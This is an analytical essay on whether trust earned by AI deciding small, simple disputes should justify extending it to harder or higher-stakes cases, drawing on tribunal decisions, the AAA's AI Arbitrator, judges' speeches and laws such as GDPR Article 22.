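# Starting AI on small, clear-cut decisions: does trust earned on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

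## Tiers, stakes and the automated handling of small disputes

Online dispute resolution uses software to settle or decide disputes. It ranges from web forms that help two parties negotiate to binding decisions that no person has reviewed. Schmitz (2019), in *Expanding Access to Remedies Through E-Court Initiatives*, includes automated decision-making in the field, alongside online negotiation, mediation and arbitration, and calls technology the "fourth party", after the two sides and the neutral person between them. The field developed in online retail, and courts and tribunals have since adopted it for small claims, traffic cases and property tax disputes. Many institutions now plan to let AI decide small, simple cases first and to give it more authority as it proves reliable. The phrase "small cases" covers several different things, which need to be separated to judge that plan.

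### One parcel, four procedures

Suppose a buyer pays 40 dollars for headphones and reports that the parcel never came. In guided negotiation, software offers the buyer a short list of remedies, usually a refund or the item itself, and sets the seller a deadline. In eBay's *Get help with an item that hasn't arrived*, the deadline is three business days. The software structures the exchange, but the buyer and seller settle the dispute themselves.

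If the buyer and seller fail to agree, an automatic rule can end the dispute. The marketplace checks the carrier's tracking data. Without a valid scan, the buyer gets the money back. With a scan at the right postcode, the seller keeps it, though a more expensive order may also need a signature (from A$750 in eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn't receive*). A person wrote the rule for missing parcels in general, but the decision about these headphones is machine-made, meaning that it takes effect without a person judging the merits.

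In a third procedure, a language model reads the messages, the listing and the tracking record and drafts a decision with reasons, which an official then signs. A decision is machine-assisted if a person signs it after a machine has advised on it or drafted it. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator, is an example. The definition does not specify how closely the person must read the draft.

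A human can also decide the whole dispute, as in *Kervin v. Roux* (2020), a case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims mainly online. The buyer had paid C$171 for a used phone. The seller first denied receiving any payment, then told the tribunal that she had sent the phone and no longer had the shipping receipt. The tribunal member found proof of payment in a bank statement and a transfer receipt. He also noted that the buyer had asked for a tracking number nine days after paying, which undercut the seller's explanation for not having the receipt. He drew an adverse inference, holding her failure to produce obvious evidence against her, and added that he would have disbelieved her anyway.

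The automatic rule would have granted the same refund in seconds because there was no proof of shipping. The two procedures give different results when the tracking data are wrong, or correct but irrelevant to the dispute.

### Stakes and difficulty

Stakes are how much harm a wrong decision does, either to one person or in total across all cases. Difficulty is how hard it is to reach the right decision, regardless of how much money is involved. A rule that wrongly denies a $40 refund to 100,000 buyers costs them $4 million in total, even though no buyer loses more than $40 and each case may have been easy.

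Institutions that widen a system's authority step by step usually do it by tiers. A tier is a class of cases in which the machine has the same degree of authority and people carry out the same checks. The and easiest way to separate tiers is by the amount in dispute, which is already on the claim form. Before the British Columbia tribunal began hearing small claims, its chair, Shannon Salter, expected to "start with a smaller amount" and raise it over time, as Brown (2017) reported in *Civil Resolution Tribunal set to launch small claims dispute tool*. The deciders there were human, but the plan was also to widen authority in steps. A monetary limit sorts cases roughly by stakes but hardly at all by difficulty.

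| | Easy to decide rightly | Hard to decide rightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | A 40-dollar parcel that no carrier ever scanned | Two parcels worth C$351.08 that tracking shows as delivered and the resident denies having |
| **High stakes** | A large debt that nobody contests | A claim that an undelivered package cost a man his job |

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Zhu v. Li* (2021) was a small but hard case. A woman moved house, and a subscription sent two parcels to her old address. Canada Post recorded one at the front door and the other at a mailbox or parcel locker. Nobody signed for either. The woman accused the person who still lived there of taking them. That person denied seeing them and pointed out that anyone can take a parcel from a doorstep. The tribunal member concluded that certainty was impossible and dismissed the claim because the applicant had the burden of proof.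 Better software would not have recovered the missing fact, so the case required a judgment about who should lose when the evidence could not settle what happened. A sorting rule based on money would have placed it in the lowest tier.

Germany's order for payment shows that a claim can be large and still easy to decide. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, every German state has automated the procedure. A creditor may claim any sum without submitting evidence, and the court does not examine whether the claim is justified before it issues the order. The debtor then has two weeks to object in writing, which blocks enforcement. If the debtor does not object, the creditor can apply for an enforceable order. The decision is easy because the debtor's silence is accepted in place of proof. Silence is a less reliable substitute than it looks, since a debtor may also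 fail to respond because they are ill or cannot understand the letter.

Stakes and difficulty can differ within a single case. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Fung v. GPM Enterprises Ltd* (2024), a customer sought C$395.93 in shipping fees for a package that never arrived. He also blamed the failure for the loss of his job and put the total at C$12,012, but later reduced his claim to C$5,000. The tribunal awarded him C$395 and nothing for the job, according to Coast Reporter's *B.C. man wins contract restitution for unsent package but not job loss*. Tracking data could settle the refund claim but could not show why an employer dismissed someone.

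From here on, a clear-cut case means one that an institution treats, perhaps mistakenly, as having one right answer that can be reached by rule or from documents alone. Amazon, for example, refused to refund a C$511.25 order in British Columbia because its records showed that a courier had handed the package to "someone" at the customer's home. According to RED FM's *Amazon must pay $20,000 after B.C. customer reports missing package* (2025), the provincial consumer regulator ordered Amazon to pay nearly C$20,000 in fines, legal fees and the refund. The regulator held that the retailer had to deliver directly to the consumer unless the consumer agreed otherwise, so Amazon would have lost even if its delivery record was accurate.

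### Why small claims attract automation

Few county court claims in England and Wales reach a hearing where someone weighs the evidence, so much of the work a machine would take over is processing. The courts received 454,000 claims in the last three months of 2025, 85% of them for money, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). In the same months, defendants contested 65,000 claims, and 13,000 went to trial. The courts issued 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026, and the Law Gazette reports that 94% were default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant does not respond. Small claims that went to trial took a median of 41 weeks to get there.

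The cost of deciding a dispute also bears little relation to the sum at stake. In *Kervin v. Roux* the tribunal's fees came to C$125 on a claim of C$171, and the thirty-paragraph decision appeared a year and a day after the buyer had paid. The tribunal used one of those paragraphs to refuse a C$6 registry fee because there was no receipt. *Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* (2023), a chapter on court-run platforms, argues that going to court makes little sense to many people when the dispute is worth less than about 500 dollars. The litigant is certain to bear the cost of travel and missed work but has only a chance of winning. An even chance of recovering 40 dollars is worth 20 dollars, which will not cover a morning's lost wages.

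So people give up by defaulting, wrongly admitting fault or never filing, according to the same chapter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims* (Tan, Paterson and Webb, 2025) notes that most potential consumer claims never reach the public courts, and cites an Australian survey in which 31% of consumers with a recent problem had not had it resolved. In *Carnegie v. Household* (2004), a class action over loans against tax refunds, the American judge Richard Posner wrote that without the class action there would be no individual suits, "as only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30" (excerpted in Open Casebook's *Certifying a Class Action*). The case covered 17 million potential claims of $15 to $30 each, or $255 million to $510 million in total.

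Without automation, many small disputes would realistically go undecided. This is a serious argument for automating small claims, but it doesn't support extending the same system to larger claims, which people do bring and courts do hear.

### What a track record can supply

A track record is the set of past decisions and known errors that someone offers as evidence that a system can be trusted. "Trusted" here can mean that there is evidence the system is reliable, that people are willing to use it, or that it is legitimate, meaning it has the right to bind a person who disagrees with the result.

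A track record can provide evidence of reliability, but only as far as the errors are known. Institutions often learn of errors through complaints, which they can measure by the appeal rate (the share of decisions that someone challenges) and the reversal rate (the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer overturns). Suppose a system decides 10,000 parcel disputes, 200 losers appeal and 50 of them win. The appeal rate is 2%, the reversal rate is 25%, and the known errors amount to 0.5% of all decisions. The 9,800 cases that nobody appealed might contain no errors or a thousand. A random audit, in which independent reviewers decide a random sample of all cases again, whether or not anyone complained, would narrow that range. An institution can also build a record before it hands over any power through shadow running, in which the system decides real cases but only the decisions made by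 people take effect.

People's willingness to use a system is only loosely related to its track record. Michigan courts began adopting the online platform Matterhorn in 2014, and *Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* reports that litigants found its proceedings fair and its software straightforward. This is good evidence that they were satisfied, but speed and convenience can also produce satisfaction. A buyer who gets 40 dollars back within two days has little reason to ask whether the refund was correct.

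An institution can lose its legitimacy through a bad record, but a good record is not enough to give it legitimacy. That also takes something such as a law, consent, or reasons that the losing party can contest. An order of the British Columbia tribunal, once filed, has the force of a Provincial Court order because a statute gives it that force, and it had that force before the tribunal had any record. A marketplace can bind its buyers and sellers because they accepted its terms. Tan and colleagues warn that online procedures built too much around informality and digitisation could fall short of the fairness, certainty and validity that people expect of public adjudication.

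### Levels of autonomy

An institution that trusts a system in one of these senses still has to choose how much to leave to people. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define the user as whoever gives the system its task, so in a tribunal the user would be the official in charge of the case, not one of the parties.

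An official who acts as operator runs the case and uses the software for help, perhaps to summarize the messages. A collaborator shares the work with the system and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives advice and direction when the system, which leads the work, requests them. An approver steps in only when the system is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential step. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

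Feng and colleagues consider the approver level ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, since mistakes there carry little risk and people save their attention. But they warn that approvers lose interest and start to rubber-stamp, and that the system may not reliably recognise which steps are consequential. A tribunal that worked at this level would produce both machine-assisted decisions, which an official signs, and machine-made decisions, where the system closes a case without an official's approval. Even signed decisions can get little review, since an official who signs 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each.

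They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable system consult its user before every action, and let a less capable one act alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A good record therefore does not oblige anyone to raise the level. The same authors propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each capping the level for one technical configuration in one operating environment. A change to either would require renewal. By that logic, a certificate for parcel disputes would not cover evictions.

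### The question and three answers

The plan to start small needs a promotion rule, which states when a system may move to a higher tier and when it must move back. Without one, the system can easily spread to cases or powers that nobody has justified giving it, a problem known as mission creep. Any promotion rule that relies on past performance also assumes transfer, meaning that reliability, or people's trust, carries over from one class of cases to another.

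How safe that assumption is depends on what changes between tiers. If the next tier contains 4,000-dollar parcels that no carrier scanned, the task is nearly the same, so the record on 40-dollar parcels is useful evidence. But each mistake costs a hundred times as much, and the parties have more reason to fake a document. If the next tier instead contains disputes like *Zhu v. Li*, the sums may be no larger, but the record comes from a different task.

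Supporters of the plan say institutions should start AI on small disputes and extend its authority as its record justifies. Others would permanently reserve some decisions for people, however good that record becomes. A third group opposes starting with small disputes, arguing that errors there most easily go unnoticed and that the people who suffer them are often least able to fight back.

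## The case for starting with small disputes and extending on the record

Any new decision-maker makes mistakes, so supporters of starting small want AI to make its first mistakes where they do the least damage. They need to believe only that an institution will check how the AI does on easy cases and act on what it finds, not that AI can already decide hard ones.

### The argument in five steps

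Early mistakes do little harm, and the institution can usually undo them. A marketplace that wrongly refuses 100 refunds of 40 dollars can repay every buyer for 4,000 dollars once it finds the fault. A court cannot so easily return a flat to a wrongly evicted tenant once someone else has moved in. An institution can also make its decisions provisional. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, an article by the developer of an experimental AI dispute service, describes an existing practice of this kind in construction. A decision binds the parties at once so that building can go on, and either side can try to overturn it later.

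Small disputes are also common, so evidence builds up quickly. If a random audit of 300 cases finds no error, the institution can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. A marketplace that closes 100,000 disputes a day reaches 300 in under five minutes. A court might need years to produce 300 large commercial judgments, and by then the software would have changed several times.

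Developers and overseers learn from small disputes. In its *Release Notes* of July 2026 for the AI Arbitrator, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) lists the faults it had repaired. One let the software work towards an award from an incomplete analysis of the issues. Another let arbitrators move on to the sums before they had given the required feedback on the key issues. An institution would much rather find such faults in a $25,000 dispute than in a $25 million one.

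As the cases accumulate, people see the system work and become more willing to use it. The evidence for this is thin. In the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not. But people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, so the comparison cannot show that experience produced the trust.

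Finally, the institution widens the system's authority, ideally under a promotion rule. It may raise the limit on claims, add another kind of dispute or remove a human check, and it can reverse the change if errors rise.

This is a good argument for starting somewhere. An institution that insists on proof from live cases before allowing any can never begin. Shadow running can supply some evidence earlier, but it cannot show how people behave when the result binds them. Only the last step requires anyone to rely on the system for cases unlike those it has already decided.

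### When the alternative is no decision

A claimant with a small dispute must often choose between a decision by AI and no decision at all. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, put the number of disputes there at some 15 million a year in his speech *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Vos, 2026). The county courts receive about 1.8 million claims a year at their late-2025 rate, roughly an eighth of that total. A small claim that goes to trial takes most of a year to get there.

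Suppose a builder is owed 5,000 dollars. A full arbitration would cost her 6,000, so she doesn't start one and recovers nothing. A machine-assisted procedure that costs 500 dollars and reaches the right result nine times in ten would leave her with 4,000 dollars on average after the fee, so it serves her better than a perfect procedure that costs more than she is owed. The law firm Akin makes a similar point about the AI Arbitrator in *International Arbitration* (2026), arguing that lower costs may keep parties from dropping claims or settling them badly.

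The queue for a human decision may also grow. Vos expects many more civil claims, because the price of a lawyer used to hold numbers down and anyone can now use a chatbot to turn a pile of documents into an arguable case for free. Bridget Mary McCormack, who launched the AI Arbitrator as the AAA's president, says it would make mistakes, as judges do, but would not have more cases than it had time for, according to an extract from The Verge in beSpacific's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

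For the person on the other side, though, no decision is often the better outcome. If a cheap procedure brings in 1,000 claims that nobody would otherwise have brought, and 700 are sound and 300 are not, then at a 10% error rate 630 people correctly recover their money and 30 people pay money they do not owe. Most supporters would reasonably accept that exchange, but those 30 people are worse off than when small claims were too expensive to bring.

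### Vos: consent first, then speed and cost

Vos developed his own version of the plan in three speeches in 2026. At the Old Bailey in February, he argued that a justice system should not spend as much on the most minor disputes as on the most serious. Most people, he said, are content with "a rougher and readier solution" for a £50 dispute than for one about millions. He cited eBay's claim to resolve 60 million disputes a year, each within 48 hours of referral and for free. If millions of people are content with that, he said, those who run the formal justice system should take notice.

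In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), given in Edinburgh in April, he predicted that dedicated programs will be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. At first the courts will use them only if the parties agree, he said, but that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" as people discover how much time and money they save. In the Lehane lecture in Sydney, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*, he predicted that people would come to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes "on economic grounds", at least at first instance. He expected change to start slowly and then perhaps accelerate.

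Vos counts some large claims as "routine". In Edinburgh he drew on a report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, which recommends considering algorithmic systems for compensation claims such as personal injury. He said that once a machine has every relevant recent judgment, working out the damages is largely mechanical. Those damages may have to pay for a lifetime of care. Vos is therefore willing to extend machine decisions to high-stakes cases, provided they are easy. This is more coherent than raising a money limit, if the cases really are easy. A table of past awards may yield a figure for a given injury, but the parties may still disagree about how bad the injury is or how long it will last.

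Vos sets several limits. He says people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and after legislation that follows a careful debate. He wants human judges to make the final appellate decisions about people's basic legal rights, and humans to go on developing legal principles, because courts are the last resort. If a government uses AI to set someone's pension, for example, that person needs somewhere to challenge the result. Vos also doubts that a machine, however reliable, could count as the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

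Vos expects machines to be reliable, but in his account their use spreads because of their speed and price, and their track record matters little. Litigants notice speed and price more readily than errors, so acceptance might spread just as fast if the machine made more mistakes than a judge.

The limit of informed consent is also hard to keep, because few people will weigh up what they are giving away once acceptance has become automatic. A claimant who can have a machine's decision in two days or a judge's in most of a year has little choice. Vos recognises such pressures, and warned in Edinburgh that heavy caseloads may push courts towards machine decisions without enough regard to whether they suit the type of case. In Sydney he said that a judge faced with 1,000 machine recommendations would inevitably end up approving them, which is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a person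 signing off decisions.

### The AI Arbitrator, from filing to signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has put this approach into practice with its AI Arbitrator. The AAA, a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, runs private arbitrations, in which parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the tool as the first that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards, the arbitrator's equivalent of judgments. Vos discussed the tool in Sydney and saw no reason in principle to stop competent commercial parties from agreeing to it.

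The AAA opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association said that a narrow first use let it test the system's accuracy, oversight and transparency. Claims could not exceed $25,000, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

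These conditions limit both the stakes and the difficulty of cases. The money limit caps the loss from a wrong award, and the documents-only rule keeps out disputes that depend on whether a live witness is telling the truth. In its fact sheet, the AAA answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases (*AI Arbitrator*, 2025). The documents-only rule does not keep out every hard case, because documents can fail to settle a dispute. In *Zhu v. Li*, for example, the tracking records could not show who had taken two parcels.

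The AAA developed the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. It trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, as it said in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). A case then runs as follows, according to the National Law Review and the AAA's own *AI Arbitrator* page:

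1. Both parties agree to use the tool. The claimant uploads a position statement, exhibits and legal authorities, and the software writes descriptions of them that the claimant can edit. The respondent answers, and further replies may follow.
2. The software draws up a checklist for conflicts of interest, which the parties confirm. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, and either party may object to the choice.
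3. The software summarises the claims, the positions and the key issues, and adds a timeline. The parties check this account and comment on it.
4. The arbitrator reviews the summaries with the parties' comments and confirms the structure for the legal analysis. The software then analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback.
5. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning, changes whatever needs changing, and signs and issues the final award.

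These are machine-assisted decisions, and the arbitrator has more chances to intervene than an official who only sees a finished draft. The parties can correct the software's account of their arguments, but they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award. So if the arbitrator signs a poor draft unchanged, the losing party has no direct way to find out.

Diana Didia, the AAA's chief technology officer, said in *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation in New York, that the association had tested the tool on completed cases before launch and now monitors it through arbitrators' edits. The standard is "human parity", not perfection, and the AAA can slow or pause expansion. Her slides contain no test results. Edits are also an ambiguous measure, since an arbitrator may leave a draft alone because it is right or because they missed a mistake.

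### Savings without awards

In its 2025 fact sheet, the AAA cited "early testing" for savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost. It also gave Akin a projection that a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days would take about 30 to 45. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the time saving in the fact sheet.

Neither estimate could have come from completed live cases at that point. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, and attributes this partly to the need for both parties to agree to use it. On the AAA's projection, a case that began in November or December would have finished by then, though four months is a short trial and parties already in arbitration had little reason to switch.

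Since March the AAA has widened the tool's scope, but the public evidence about its decisions has hardly grown. In early December 2026 its AI Arbitrator page offered the tool for commercial as well as construction cases, still with two parties and documents only. The AAA now attributes the savings on that page to "early results from the AI Arbitrator" in construction disputes, and in one place puts the cost saving at 35–45%. The page doesn't give the number of cases or awards, or how often arbitrators changed the drafts or parties challenged the results. The July release notes warned that some parties might receive duplicate emails after a final award, but the AAA could have found that fault in testing, so the warning doesn't establish that anyone had received a real award. The tool may have issued awards since March, but there is no published record from which an outsider could judge them.

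### Extension ahead of the record

The AAA announced plans to extend its tool before the tool had decided any cases. In September 2025, two months before launch, it said it would add more industries, other types of dispute and higher-value claims in 2026. At launch it said it also planned to include cross-border cases and proceedings with more than two parties in later phases. By May 2026 it planned to move next to disputes between healthcare providers and the insurers who pay them, which the National Law Review described as suitable because they are numerous and usually small. The AAA also expects to use the tool for consumer and employment cases eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

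Some of these moves are smaller than they sound. A commercial dispute over an unpaid invoice may involve much the same work as a construction one, and a human arbitrator still signs the award. Employment cases would be a much bigger change, since they often depend on motive and conflicting accounts of what somebody said.

The AAA may also have good internal evidence for each step. In a video on the tool's guardrails and oversight (*AI Arbitrator*), it presents its performance evaluations as support for expanding into more industries and case types. But extending authority on the basis of a track record requires building that record first, and the AAA set its timetable in advance. Nobody outside the AAA can tell what result would have made it wait, and the public evidence might look much the same if the pilot had gone badly.

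The argument's first step, that early errors are reversible, also applies less well to arbitration than to online shopping. American courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine the reasoning behind an award, and he doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to set one aside.

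A small sum can make a challenge harder still. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, because the case raised no issue of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states. A $25,000 claim would also fall short. The losing party may still be able to try a state court, but few people will pay a lawyer to contest such a small award.

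Courts elsewhere may be more willing to intervene. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported in June 2026 that a Canadian court had set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Parties who want to be able to reject an award can also ask the AI Arbitrator for a non-binding one. The filing form selected a binding award by default until the AAA corrected that fault in its July update.

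### What a record of volunteers can show

Requiring both sides to agree protects the parties, but it also means the tool decides fewer disputes and builds a track record more slowly. If one claimant in five and one respondent in five would accept the tool, and neither's attitude depends on the other's, both would accept it in only one dispute in 25.

A small number of cases can fail to reveal a high error rate. If independent reviewers checked the first ten awards and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence. Thirty faultless awards would lower that limit to about 10%. The second step of the argument, that a high volume of cases yields evidence quickly, works for a marketplace because its users have already accepted the procedure in the terms and conditions. It works much less well when two businesses already in a dispute have to agree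 on a new procedure.

The disputes that do arrive are also unlikely to be typical. A subcontractor who is owed 18,000 dollars wants a fast decision, but a contractor who is short of cash gains from every month of delay and can decline to use the tool. When both parties agree to use it, they probably have tidier documents and a narrower disagreement. A thousand good awards in such cases would be evidence of how the tool handles cooperative parties, but much weaker evidence of how it handles someone who withholds papers or floods the file with irrelevant ones.

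More cases would come in if parties agreed in advance to use the tool. The National Law Review notes that existing contracts under AAA rules do not automatically opt anyone in, and suggests that lawyers consider whether to opt in when they draft new ones. If large companies wrote the tool into their standard contracts, the record would include reluctant parties and so be more informative. But those parties would be reluctant because they had not really chosen the tool, since homeowners and employees seldom negotiate arbitration clauses. That would weaken the informed consent on which Vos relies.

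The AAA has a second tool, the Resolution Simulator, which produces a non-binding decision from one party's submission. According to Quinn Emanuel, the association hopes this low-stakes trial will ease scepticism. It may well do so, but no opponent answers the submission, so a persuasive simulation is poor evidence that the real tool would decide correctly.

It would be better to test the AI Arbitrator on completed disputes, as the AAA has already done. A larger test could include cases whose parties would never have volunteered. It would have to use cases that the developers had kept out of the training data. Two human arbitrators would also have to decide the same cases separately, because we need to know how often humans agree with each other to judge whether the AI matches them.

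## The case for a permanent limit on what machines decide

Even if a machine matched human arbitrators on every kind of case in those tests, some people would still not let it decide whether a tenant loses her home or a father sees his children. They accept machine decisions in small disputes, but they deny that success there justifies letting a machine decide larger ones.

### What an accuracy record leaves out

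A law professor who correctly predicted every eviction judgment for ten years still could not order an eviction. A newly appointed judge can do so on her first morning, with no record. Her legitimacy comes from her lawful appointment and her accountability for how she uses her power, rather than from a run of correct answers. She must hear the tenant and give reasons, and a higher court can overturn her decision.

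Supporters of a limit also appeal to equity, which means softening a general rule where it would be unjust in a particular case, and to mercy, which means treating someone more gently than the law requires. A judge who gives a tenant six extra weeks because the tenant's son is ill is not correcting an error, and an audit that sorts decisions into right and wrong would probably miss what the judge did.

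Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, holds a strong version of this view. He wrote in June 2026 that a judge needs "an ability to empathise with human beings", as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human. Vos expects people to accept machine decisions in small disputes because they are quick and cheap. Both could be right, since Sumption's prediction is about people who lose.

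Legitimacy and mercy are reasons to reserve different cases for human judges. If a statute obliges the court to order eviction once arrears reach a fixed level, the judge cannot show mercy, even though a home is at stake. A buyer who returns a £20 kettle a day late because she was in hospital has a good case for an exception, though little is at stake. A limit based on stakes would send the eviction to a judge and the kettle to a machine, while a limit based on discretion would do the reverse.

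Supporters of a permanent limit who appeal to legitimacy also have trouble explaining why machines may decide small disputes, since an order to pay £20 binds the loser too. They can answer that a legislature, or the parties themselves, authorised the machine, but a legislature could authorise a machine to decide evictions as well. So the argument establishes that accuracy is not enough and that somebody with the proper authority must approve each extension. To justify a permanent limit, they need a further claim, such as Sumption's that a person facing a grave loss is owed a decision by someone able to understand what that loss means. Evidence about error rates could not refute that claim.

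### Briggs on the kettle and the home

Lord Briggs, a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, takes a more tentative position in *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), an address he gave in Oxford in May. Like Vos, he expects free chatbots to bring a "tsunami" of small and moderate claims, which court staff and judges will take far longer to read than the software took to write. The civil courts lost their annual surplus of about £100 million in the pandemic, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund many more judges while the criminal courts have such a backlog. He thinks AI that only summarises files and helps with research will not save nearly enough time, so he asks whether machines should replace judges, and in which cases.

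He guesses that the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a small dispute, such as one over a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would "at the moment" prefer a human if the case threatened their liberty, their home or access to their children, or could ruin them financially. He sees "a hard-to-define threshold or spectrum" between the two, and says the line may well shift over time.

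Briggs calls the choice of where to set the limit "the democratic question". He thinks the public should make it, and taxpayers in particular, because they would have to pay for human judges when robots could work faster and more cheaply. He does not think judges should decide whether they or robots resolve people's disputes, but he wants them to speak up about what human judges contribute.

This limit is weaker than Sumption's because it rests on what the public prefers, which a good record could change. Years of satisfactory decisions about kettles might make people more relaxed about larger ones. There is also little evidence of what the public prefers. Briggs says his guess comes from discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years ago, well before anyone could ask a chatbot for legal advice.

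Letting taxpayers set the limit also carries a risk for the people it protects. Most taxpayers will never face eviction or a hearing about their children, but all of them would share the savings from replacing judges with machines. A majority might therefore give up a safeguard that they do not expect to need. This is a reason to put the limit in a constitution or a human rights treaty, where an ordinary vote cannot easily remove it.

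Briggs also objects to who owns the machines. Judges swear to deliver justice "without fear or favour", but the AI platforms belong to a few large, mainly American companies that owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. This is a serious objection to buying judgments from those companies, but it would be weaker against a model that the courts ran and controlled themselves.

### What judges in England and Wales have decided

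For now the judiciary has set a stricter limit than the one Briggs thinks the public would accept. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026 declared that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it a month before he was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls, Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

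AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable.

These rules depend on the kind of task rather than the stakes. A judge must decide the kettle dispute as well as the eviction, while AI may assist even where someone's liberty is at risk. The government plans to test AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, to analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*.

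The judiciary has not called its limit permanent, and will review its approach as the technology develops and it gains experience from pilots. But those pilots cover tasks such as transcription, summaries, redaction and building chronologies. A faultless chronology is very weak evidence that a machine should decide which witness to believe, so the judges could gather years of results without learning much about whether AI can judge.

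### Four limits in law and policy

Lawmakers and governments have drawn the line in other places. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act governs decisions by public authorities. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers automated decisions about individuals by both companies and public bodies. The EU's AI Act has special rules for AI in courts, and a Canadian directive binds most federal departments.

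| Rule | What the line follows | What can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's section 35a | Kind of judgment | A law that permits automation or removes the official's choice |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Stakes, and whether a person takes part | Consent, a contract or a statute |
| EU AI Act, on courts | Kind of task | A change to the Act or to its list of high-risk uses |
| Canada's directive | Mainly stakes, but plain rule-following is exempt | A new assessment |

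None of the four lines directly follows difficulty, which matters most to whether a machine will get a case right.

Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of assessment). An official has discretion if she may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, for example whether to make an owner pull down an illegal extension. She has a margin of assessment if the law lets her judge whether a condition is met, as when an examiner grades a paper.

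A demand for a million euros can pass this test if a fixed formula produces the figure, while a decision to waive a 20-euro fee fails if the official may choose whether to waive it. A decision can also pass when the facts behind it are hard to establish. It can be very hard to determine whether two benefit claimants live together as a couple, for example, even if the law leaves no choice about what follows.

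A limit that reserves discretionary decisions for officials would exclude even a system that had matched their choices 10,000 times in a row. But the limit can also give a government that wants to automate a reason to abolish the discretion it was meant to protect. If the legislature replaces "the authority may waive the fee" with "the authority must waive the fee for anyone earning less than 1,000 euros a month", a machine can make the decision. The official can then no longer help someone who earns 1,001 euros and has just lost everything in a fire.

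Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless one of three exceptions applies, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. None of these exceptions depends on how accurate the system has been.

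Because Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an institution may try to avoid it by adding a person who does little. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in its *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision (*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, 2026). So if the score has in effect settled a loan refusal, a bank employee's signature may not take the case outside Article 22.

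Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but a 2025 Act now permits most solely automated decisions by default. The main exception covers decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports criticism that the Act is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement. Under the new default, an organisation need not show that its system performed well on minor decisions before using it for significant ones.

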